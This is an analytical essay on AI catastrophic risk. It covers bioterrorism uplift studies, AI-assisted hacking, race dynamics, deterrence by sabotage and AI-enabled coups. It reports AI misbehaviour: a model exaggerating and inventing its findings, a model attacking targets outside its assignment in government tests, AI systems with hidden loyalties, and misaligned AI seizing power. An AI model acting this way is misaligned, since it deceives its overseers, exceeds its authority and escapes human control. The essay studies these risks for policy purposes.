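By this standard the evidence was poor. Anthropic had published warnings based on its own tests, but not the data behind them. In the most cited experiment, groups of students without advanced scientific training questioned chatbots about causing a pandemic. They got worrying answers, but the researchers had no comparison group that used only a search engine, so they could not tell what the chatbots had added. A later experiment on the 1918 influenza virus, partly by the same team, also lacked such a group. 1a3orn concluded that none of these studies could have shown open models to be safe, even if they were.

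According to 1a3orn's essay, Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, where two of the student experiment's authors worked, and at least $5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. It had also funded another cited paper's author and the Center for AI Safety, which cited the same experiment. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know the answer and funded badly designed studies by mistake, or it might have got the citations it wanted for a policy it already favoured. The truth could also lie somewhere in between.

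Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that several AI researchers had shared the essay. One reader, commenting on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the accusation against Open Philanthropy mattered more than the rest and that people should not stay silent about it.

Replies under *Propaganda or Science* disputed the accusation. A researcher who had worked for 18 months at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project that the funder had suggested, and guessed that Open Philanthropy had not asked for the bioweapons studies. The same person pointed out that Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute. A researcher there had written the paper that 1a3orn cited for the opposite view, that knowledge is not the main obstacle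 to making a biological weapon.

Others thought 1a3orn had not clearly distinguished present models from future ones. The policy paper says in a footnote that it does not claim existing models are too risky. 1a3orn agreed that the essay should have paid more attention to this, but objected that the paper made claims about the distant future and then recommended policies that would begin soon.

A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded the work, said that people who study biological weapons often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, so outsiders see only part of what convinced them. The employee admitted that these people might still have misread their secret evidence. 1a3orn replied that anyone who wants new laws on the basis of secrets must be "absolutely above reproach" in everything they do show, and should pay critics to work with them.

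The criticism of the experiments held up better than the criticism of the funder. One of the policy paper's authors agreed that the points about the quality of the cited research were valid. One of the influenza study's authors agreed that a comparison with Google would have made the study more rigorous, but insisted that future models would matter because they could act as cheap expert tutors. Nobody produced evidence that Open Philanthropy had ordered a particular result. Even so, a funder can bias a field by choosing to support people who already share its concerns. Karnofsky's 2016 worry about incentives was about this kind of bias, and the replies don't resolve it.

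### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that included the comparison missing from the early studies. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For the trial, the chatbots ran without the companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

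The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful.

The chatbot group did somewhat better on most tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, but it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with chatbots also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about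 85%.

The trial was too small to answer its question. Its designers had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the chatbot group would finish the central tasks, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% for the same groups in a companion survey. Because few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that chatbots were useless, but better evidence that they had not turned novices into competent virologists. For the three central tasks together, the upper end of the model's interval was 2.35. Even if that figure were right, about 85% of the novices with chatbots would have failed.

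Participants' opinions are consistent with this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the weeks, people with chatbots came to see them as less useful, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial. Each had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the design. Whatever result they hoped for, they funded a study that could have embarrassed either side, the kind 1a3orn had found missing in 2023.

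The real task would be harder than the trial in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate stages into a complete project. In the same Semafor article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists also expected the physical engineering to remain very difficult, even with AI designed for biology. But a determined group might have more than eight weeks and could include trained scientists.

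The models have also improved since mid-2025. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its assessment does not contradict the trial. Hong and colleagues pointed out that an expert can spot a chatbot's mistakes and ask better questions. A model could therefore help a state laboratory a great deal and a beginner very little.

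Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the biological risk from AI tools depends on whom they help most. It notes that the average American mass shooter is a lone man in his thirties with no particular expertise or resources. If AI gave such people the skills of a virologist, far more potential attackers would have the means to cause a pandemic. The article also quotes Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects researchers to ask questions of AI agents, which will then run specialised biological software for them. People without training could then use tools that now require it.

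Intent is the hardest part to measure. One commenter under *Propaganda or Science* argued that deliberate attacks of this sort hardly ever happen even where they may be feasible, and expected this to remain true with better models. But the forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* suggests that if developers openly released models that could significantly help amateurs, about 100,000 more people would die each year on average, mostly because of a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. It puts that added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and COVID's death toll at about 30 million. Since 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000, the full estimate requires a higher probability or deadlier pandemics as well.

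The post calls its estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on the number of at least slightly competent bioterrorists. If *n* groups each have an independent chance *p* of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, the chance of disaster that year is 1% for one group, nearly 10% for ten, and 63% for a hundred. Testing a chatbot doesn't reveal *n*, which is one reason it is hard to turn capability tests into estimates of risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) addresses this problem. Righetti was also a senior author of the laboratory trial.

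### Hackers with AI

Hackers work mostly on computers, so they face fewer of the physical obstacles that held back the novices in the laboratory. They also attack constantly, so there is much less doubt about their intent.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic's own account from November 2025, reports that hackers used the company's model Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the hackers were working for the Chinese state. By its estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results.

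These attackers already had a motive and knew how to hack. AI mainly saved them labour, much as Brundage and colleagues had predicted when they wrote that it could make existing attacks cheaper. The case also supports an idea they had raised as an open question, that developers might limit misuse by offering AI as a central service instead of releasing the underlying software. Anthropic could detect the campaign and ban the accounts because the hackers were using its service, whereas no company would have been monitoring them if they had run a downloaded model on their own computers.

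AI systems have since become better hackers. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the newest models were improving on its tests faster than the earlier trend. In September, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's Astra with its cyber safeguards off. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile user could deliberately use the same skill, though these attacks were not misuse because nobody had ordered them.

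OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. It released a version that refuses advanced hacking requests and planned to give the full abilities only to a small group of testers. Such limits may keep out ordinary criminals, but Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that well-funded attackers could get round access restrictions by stealing the code.

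## Power shifts between states, companies and small groups

Open Philanthropy's early documents also raised the possibility that AI would change who can coerce whom. This risk differs from misuse by a hacker or terrorist, who can do great damage without gaining power over anyone. One country or company might get so far ahead in AI that nobody could resist it. Rivals who saw this coming might go to war to prevent it. Within a country, a few people might use AI to take over the state.

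### A lead that becomes control

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The holder could be a government, a company or an AI system that had escaped human control. Open Philanthropy's cause report mentions the idea only in a note quoting Bostrom's summary, where the superintelligence itself gains the advantage. The misuse Karnofsky feared in 2016 could have the same result, but he did not explain how anyone's lead would grow so large. Dewey came closest to explaining this in 2017, when he described a government or company exploiting a strong lead.

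How power shifts depends a lot on how quickly AI improves. If AI goes from human-level ability to far beyond it within days, the first project may complete that transition before the next one begins it. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time and keep one another in check.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a lead in AI could quickly become overwhelming because AI systems could do the research that produces better AI systems. They call the fully automated version "intelligence recursion". Two critics, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, had pointed out that the United States and China were probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become overwhelming once the research is automated.

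Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leader's AI systems begin to do ten years' worth of research every year. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would previously have taken five years. If the rival then speeds up equally, it is still six months behind, but the technological gap is ten times as large as it was at the start.

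To turn a research lead into control over rivals, the leader has to build working weapons or products before the rivals copy its designs, and it has to be able to stop them from retaliating. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not gain control of the Soviet Union.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that any lead in AI would be enough to disarm a nuclear power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he notes that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon argues that, for the same reason, even massive economic growth from AI would not let a country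 safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

He considers how a country without advanced AI might respond to one that has it. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks to keep out AI hackers. If AI made missile defence far more effective, the country without advanced AI could smuggle small nuclear devices into the other, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Its generals could choose between attack plans by privately tossing a coin, which no computer could predict. To destroy all its weapons at once, an attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right in an operation nobody could test beforehand. Even a brilliant AI design for a drone swarm would need factories to build it and an army that had made the thousands of decisions needed to use it.

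Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. His argument is also mainly about invasion, and a country with secure borders can still lose most of its markets and influence. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally can take little reassurance from his argument.

Leads can also be short-lived. Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, partly because of better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised. Rivals can also steal technology, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax.

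In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares AI competition to both a sprint and a marathon. In the marathon, countries accumulate the gains from AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that builds the best systems first but copes badly when they fail could fall behind a slower but better prepared one. This is plausible if the leader's advantage stays moderate, but not if the leader can end the competition while it is ahead.

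The think tank RAND published both Jackson's paper and the volume with Fearon's chapter. According to the volume, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were among those who made or recommended gifts to RAND's initiative on the geopolitics of AGI, but donors have no influence over its findings. Open Philanthropy therefore supported an initiative that published some of the best arguments against the fear of a decisive lead.

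### War to prevent a future loss

The fear that a lead in AI would bring world domination could start a war, even if that fear were mistaken. The 2015 cause report raised this danger only briefly, and neither it nor Karnofsky's 2016 post explained why a government would choose war over negotiation.

Decades earlier, and without reference to AI, Fearon (1995) explained in *Rationalist explanations for war* why rational governments might fight. War is costly and risky, so under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon found two main reasons why they might still fail to reach one. First, each government knows things about its own strength and determination that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Second, they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides like a settlement today but know that one of them will later be strong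 enough to break it and will want to.

A simplified example shows how a commitment problem can cause a war. Two states dispute something that yields 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in total. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The currently stronger state has a 60% chance of winning, so it can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war. By next year, however, its rival will have powerful military AI.

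Suppose the rival's chance of winning will then be 80%. With nine years left, the prize will be worth 90, so the rival can expect 0.8 × 90 − 10 = 62 from a war and will settle for no less. The declining state can keep at most 28 of the 90. Even if the rival lets it have the whole 10 in the first year, peace is worth at most 10 + 28 = 38 to it, so it does better by attacking now.

If the rival's later chance of winning is only 55%, it can expect 0.55 × 90 − 10 = 39.5 from a later war. The declining state can then keep up to 50.5, and peace can be worth up to 60.5 to it. The rival also prefers this to war today, from which it can expect only 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so a bargain is possible. With these numbers, peace remains possible until the rival's later chance of winning exceeds two thirds.

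In the 80% case, the war leaves each side 10 worse off than a permanent 60–40 split would. The rival would gladly promise this split today, but next year it could demand more, and nobody could force it to keep its word. The danger comes from a large, rapid shift in power combined with the lack of a binding promise. A rival that grows only moderately stronger need not provoke a war.

A rival's superintelligence would be an extreme case of such a change. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They think a country like Russia, with a weak AI industry,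 might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

The declining state attacks because its leaders believe the 80% figure, whether or not it is correct. Karl Mueller, who wrote another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. This makes Fearon's later argument considerably less reassuring. Fearon may be right that AI will never make it safe to attack a nuclear power, but a frightened government that disagrees could start a war anyway.

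The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have got, and that a faster, more open race could therefore be safer than a slow one. Her argument depends on openness, but governments that expect AI to decide their security have strong reasons to keep their progress secret.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for keeping the peace. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The three expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, and they want to turn this threat into a stable system of deterrence. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

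MAIM relies on the threat of disabling an AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a MAIM situation may arise by default. It describes an escalation ladder that begins with cyberattacks and the poisoning of AI models and ends with the destruction of data centres or the supply chains for AI chips.

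Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to discuss which activities, such as intelligence recursion, would provoke sabotage. They also recommend inspections, and they want data centres built far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. They say states should avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

The proposal addresses the commitment problem fairly directly. In the numerical example, sabotage that kept the rival's later chance of winning at 55% would make a peaceful bargain possible again. The proposal works only if the sabotage costs much less than a war and does not start one.

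A threat also deters a country only if defying it is worse than giving in. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country loses its AI project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could apply pressure gradually, and that protecting a project against sabotage would take money and time away from research. They doubt that a state expecting this response would pursue superintelligence at all costs. Most of their answer explains how MAIM could slow a determined country, which may be worth doing but falls short of deterring it.

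Arnold's main objection is that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and photograph data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much and is far easier to hide. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and order an unnecessary attack. They might also miss a real breakthrough. Each side could fear that the other was about to strike and conclude that it had to strike first. Better spying would help, but an agent who can monitor a rival's project can often steal its secrets too.

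David Abecassis, another critic, argues that intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, so a state that waited for it to begin would respond too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, but a government that has prepared to sabotage its rivals and said it will do so seems more likely to act on a false alarm.

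Critics also question what exactly would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, questions whether MAIM has the clear red lines on which nuclear deterrence relied. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares the proposal with established conditions for successful deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line, and finds that it falls short in its current form. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a vague threshold such as "AGI" useless, but think some ambiguity can help. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

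Hendrycks and his co-authors want AI projects to remain vulnerable, because they think vulnerability discourages reckless projects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend almost the opposite. They would make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an enemy would gain less by attacking it. They blame much of the danger on the expectation that whoever gets AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

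The two sides have different attackers in mind. Resilience discourages an enemy who hopes to cripple an AI industry easily, but it can alarm an enemy who fears what that industry will produce. In the numerical example, it removes the easy option of sabotage without reducing the rival's later chance of winning. Resilience can bring peace only if leaders also believe that finishing second is survivable. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* therefore combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. The assurances face the same commitment problem unless each rival can check that the other is keeping its promises.

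### Seizing power inside a country

Fearon also thinks that if AI really did give its owner godlike powers, it would make little sense to race for them, because no system of accountability could be secure enough for people to trust even their own leaders with such powers.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how leaders or other insiders might abuse AI systems to seize power. Anyone who wants to seize a state illegally normally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running and enough of the public to go along, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need to persuade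 fewer people. A very small group, perhaps even one person, could then overthrow an established democracy.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors:

| Risk factor | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems openly loyal to one leader | A president replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president | Laws and design rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and limits on how governments may use them |
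| AI systems with secret loyalties | The head of an AI company builds military robots that pass their security tests but later obey the company's head | Independent audits that look for hidden loyalties, and military AI from several competing suppliers |
| Exclusive access to the most powerful AI | A few executives or officials keep the best systems for hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design to themselves | Access for several independent institutions, and outside oversight of AI projects |

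A company executive with no army could become a danger if the company's AI systems were secretly loyal to that executive. If the armed forces bought those systems, the executive wouldn't have to recruit a single officer. A secretly loyal system that helps to build its successors may also pass the loyalty on to them, and everyone who inspects the code may be relying on tools from the same company.

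A coup of this kind would count as misuse in Karnofsky's 2016 scheme, and the 2015 cause report had already mentioned social control and automated military command. But neither document says that AI could make human cooperation unnecessary, a point Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider crucial. A general who acquires a more powerful conventional weapon, such as a new bomb, still needs people to obey him.

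There are good reasons to doubt that an AI-enabled coup will happen soon. Armies adopt new equipment slowly, and a president who began replacing the whole officer corps with software would give the officers and parliament plenty of warning. Plotters would need systems that work reliably in the confusion of a real coup, which they could not rehearse openly. Successful coups in rich democracies are also very rare, but this may be partly because they require many willing helpers, whom AI could replace. The risk from exclusive access to superior AI is harder to dismiss than the risk from an army of robots, because a small group could use such AI for blackmail, hacking or propaganda long before machines had replaced any soldiers.

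The plotters must also be able to trust their own AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, participants considered a case in which AI systems take over a country for someone and then hand over power as instructed, which would be some evidence that alignment was working. One commenter warned, however, that a human coup attempt could make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would have to rely on AI to carry out the takeover and could not easily use people to control it.

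The proposed safeguards can make other kinds of misuse harder to prevent. If only one institution has access to the most capable AI, its leaders may be tempted to abuse it, but each additional institution with access is another place from which a terrorist or spy could steal it. Davidson and his co-authors favour sharing access among several institutions that can watch one another, which is very different from releasing the software to everyone. Someone would still have to decide which institutions qualify, and a government planning to stay in power illegally could not be trusted with that decision.

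Anthropic addressed the problem in the constitution it published in January 2026 to guide how its Claude models behave. The company reasoned that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that replacing those others with AI might remove an important check. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. If the training works, this could stop a customer or a minister who can't retrain the model. It would protect much less against insiders who can retrain the model to obey them, so outsiders would still need a way to check what the company has built.

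## Why competition to build AI first can reduce safety

Karnofsky mentioned "racing" in only one sentence of his 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, warning that institutions in a hurry to deploy powerful AI might not take sufficient precautions. He did not explain why they would neglect safety. A catastrophic accident would harm the company or government that caused it along with everyone else, so even a selfish developer has a good reason to be careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, to show how developers who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

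### A model of the race

The model assumes that several teams compete to build the first true AI, and that this AI will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

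In the model, a team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning safely. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe success.

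Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. Call the leader's advantage in capability *D* and the leader's safety level *s*. The trailing team can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *D*. If it goes just below that level, it wins and can expect a payoff of almost *s* − *D*, the chance that its own AI is safe. If it accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the trailing team values that success at 1 − *e*. It therefore does better by undercutting the leader whenever

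*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1.

For example, if *D* is 0.3, *e* is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the trailing team can win with a level just under 0.5. Winning is then worth almost 0.5 to the trailing team and losing is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it cuts its precautions to win. If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the trailing team, so it gains nothing by undercutting the leader. The risk of disaster is then 40%. With the same *D*, the risk is 70% if *e* is 1 and zero if *e* is 0.3.

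Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety level, though without this algebra. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually by trimming their precautions in response to each other.

The trailing team never builds anything in this example. The danger comes entirely from the leader's fear of being overtaken, and both teams would be better off if they could agree on complete safety. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the trailing team's from 0.3 to 0.5. But once the leader had committed to complete safety, the trailing team could break the agreement, win with a safety level just under 0.7 and expect a payoff of almost 0.7. This is much like the commitment problem Fearon identified as a cause of war.

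### More teams and more information

When there are more than two teams, the leader has to worry about the second-best one. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. If *µ* is high, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. If *µ* is close to zero, capability hardly matters, and a team can win only by taking risks.

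They calculated the risk of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know. With *µ* at 2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, their formulas give these results:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. In this example, the gap averages 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks under these conditions and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

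Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know a rival is right behind it has less reason to panic. They thought research groups in 2013 were close to this position, since the groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

A risky outcome requires every team to be weak if teams know only their own capabilities, but it only requires the top two to be close if they know everyone's. Both situations become less likely as *µ* rises, but the chance that every team is weak falls faster, so private knowledge is safer than public when *µ* is high. When enmity and *µ* are both low, however, public knowledge can be safer.

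Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change how much skill matters, which depends largely on the technology, though funders might favour research methods that offer little reward for taking risks. They were more hopeful about reducing enmity through joint projects, shared discoveries and trust between nations. They recommended that teams merge. Secrecy might sometimes reduce the risk, but it would make trust harder to build.

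The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1 or how much a given precaution reduces capability. The model is more useful for working out which changes would make a race safer, though some of its conclusions about that depend on assumptions that later researchers changed.

### What openness does to a lead

In 2015 and 2016 many AI researchers published their methods freely, and OpenAI's founders presented openness as a way to make AI safer. Elon Musk, a co-founder, argued that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could have an "AI superpower". In *Clopen AI*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Krakovna (2016) reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many feared concentrating the power to create advanced AI in a few hands.

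In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom agreed that openness would make it harder for one developer to monopolise the benefits of AI. But he thought it would also make the last stages of a race much closer. If everyone has the same algorithms and source code, developers differ mainly in how much data and computing power they have, and more of them will be near the front. In the two-team example with an enmity of 0.5, a leader whose advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 has to reduce its safety level from 0.6 to 0.2, and the risk of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%.

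Bostrom described two ways a close race could prevent a developer from making its AI safe. Some safety work may be possible only once the rest of the system exists. If designing and testing the controls takes another six months, a developer with a two-month lead can't finish them without falling behind. Other precautions may permanently weaken the system. A safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, and only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include at least one that will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

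He did not conclude that developers should keep everything secret. Openness has different effects depending on what a developer reveals:

- Sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good to him, provided it didn't reveal too much else.
- Openness about a project's goals and how it is governed could build trust, and rivals who expect to benefit from one another's success have less reason to rush.
- Openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare, but might also make the race more intense.

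Outsiders might be especially useful for safety work. Bostrom reasoned that developers get much more feedback about whether their AI works than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety.

An algorithm published decades before the end of a race will probably have spread everywhere by then anyway, so a project could publish freely at first and become secretive later. But Bostrom noted that a promise of openness means little if the developer can withdraw it just when its AI becomes powerful. Rivals would then have no reason to expect a share of the benefits.

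If he is right, it is harder to address races and concentrated power at the same time. A careful developer could use a large lead to make its AI safe, but an ambitious one could use it to dominate everyone else. Musk worried mainly about the ambitious developer, while Bostrom's warning about pauses is most persuasive if the leader is careful. The policy adopted by OpenAI, which received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017, might therefore reduce one danger by increasing the other.

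### Later models with luck and waiting

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win. Research is rarely so predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If one state's score exceeds the other's by *L*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mL*)).

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. Luck matters a lot when *m* is low, but matters less as *m* rises, until even a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52.5% chance of winning if *m* is 1, about 65% if *m* is 6, and more than 99% if *m* is 50. As *m* approaches infinity, the leader's safety level approaches its level in the 2013 model, which is *D*/*e*, capped at 1.

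Risk generally increases with decisiveness. If cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, the state gains little for the danger it creates. The earlier warning about information is also weaker when luck plays a larger role. When each state learns how capable the other is, they may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, the switch came when *m* was 6. This gives some support to Kreps's view that a more open race could be safer, as long as small leads do not settle the outcome.

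They illustrate decisiveness with the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the estimates were much more precise, and the United States was spending heavily on the project and could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller and some of his colleagues still worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger their own calculations had shown to be improbable.

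This history fits the theory, but decisiveness may not be what made the Americans more secretive and more willing to take risks. The United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it far more reason to fear a German victory. In the model's terms, enmity and decisiveness rose at about the same time, so either could explain the change.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing state may carry out dangerous tests before the race is over. In that case, a state's precautions put only that state at a disadvantage in the race but also protect its rival, so both states take fewer. If the states know nothing about anyone's capability, enmity is at its maximum, and both states have equal influence on the risk, each chooses half the safety level it would have chosen if only the winner could cause a disaster.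 The exception is when the race is already so safe that the maximum level applies.

The 2013 model also has each team choose its precautions once. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) lets states either use a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. This can reverse the usual conclusion that closer races are more dangerous. A state that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it takes risks, so it may as well wait. A state that has caught up can also wait, because it has a fair chance of winning with a safer version. A state in between is more dangerous, because it is close enough to win by taking risks but too far behind to expect to win with a safer version.

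Stafford and colleagues found that a trailing state gambles only if the rivals are highly hostile. In that case, the shared risk falls when the trailing state catches up with the leader. If the rivals are less hostile, the trailing state holds back until it draws level, and its progress makes the race more dangerous. A policy that slows the trailing state, for example by restricting its access to computer chips, could therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the policy leaves that state.

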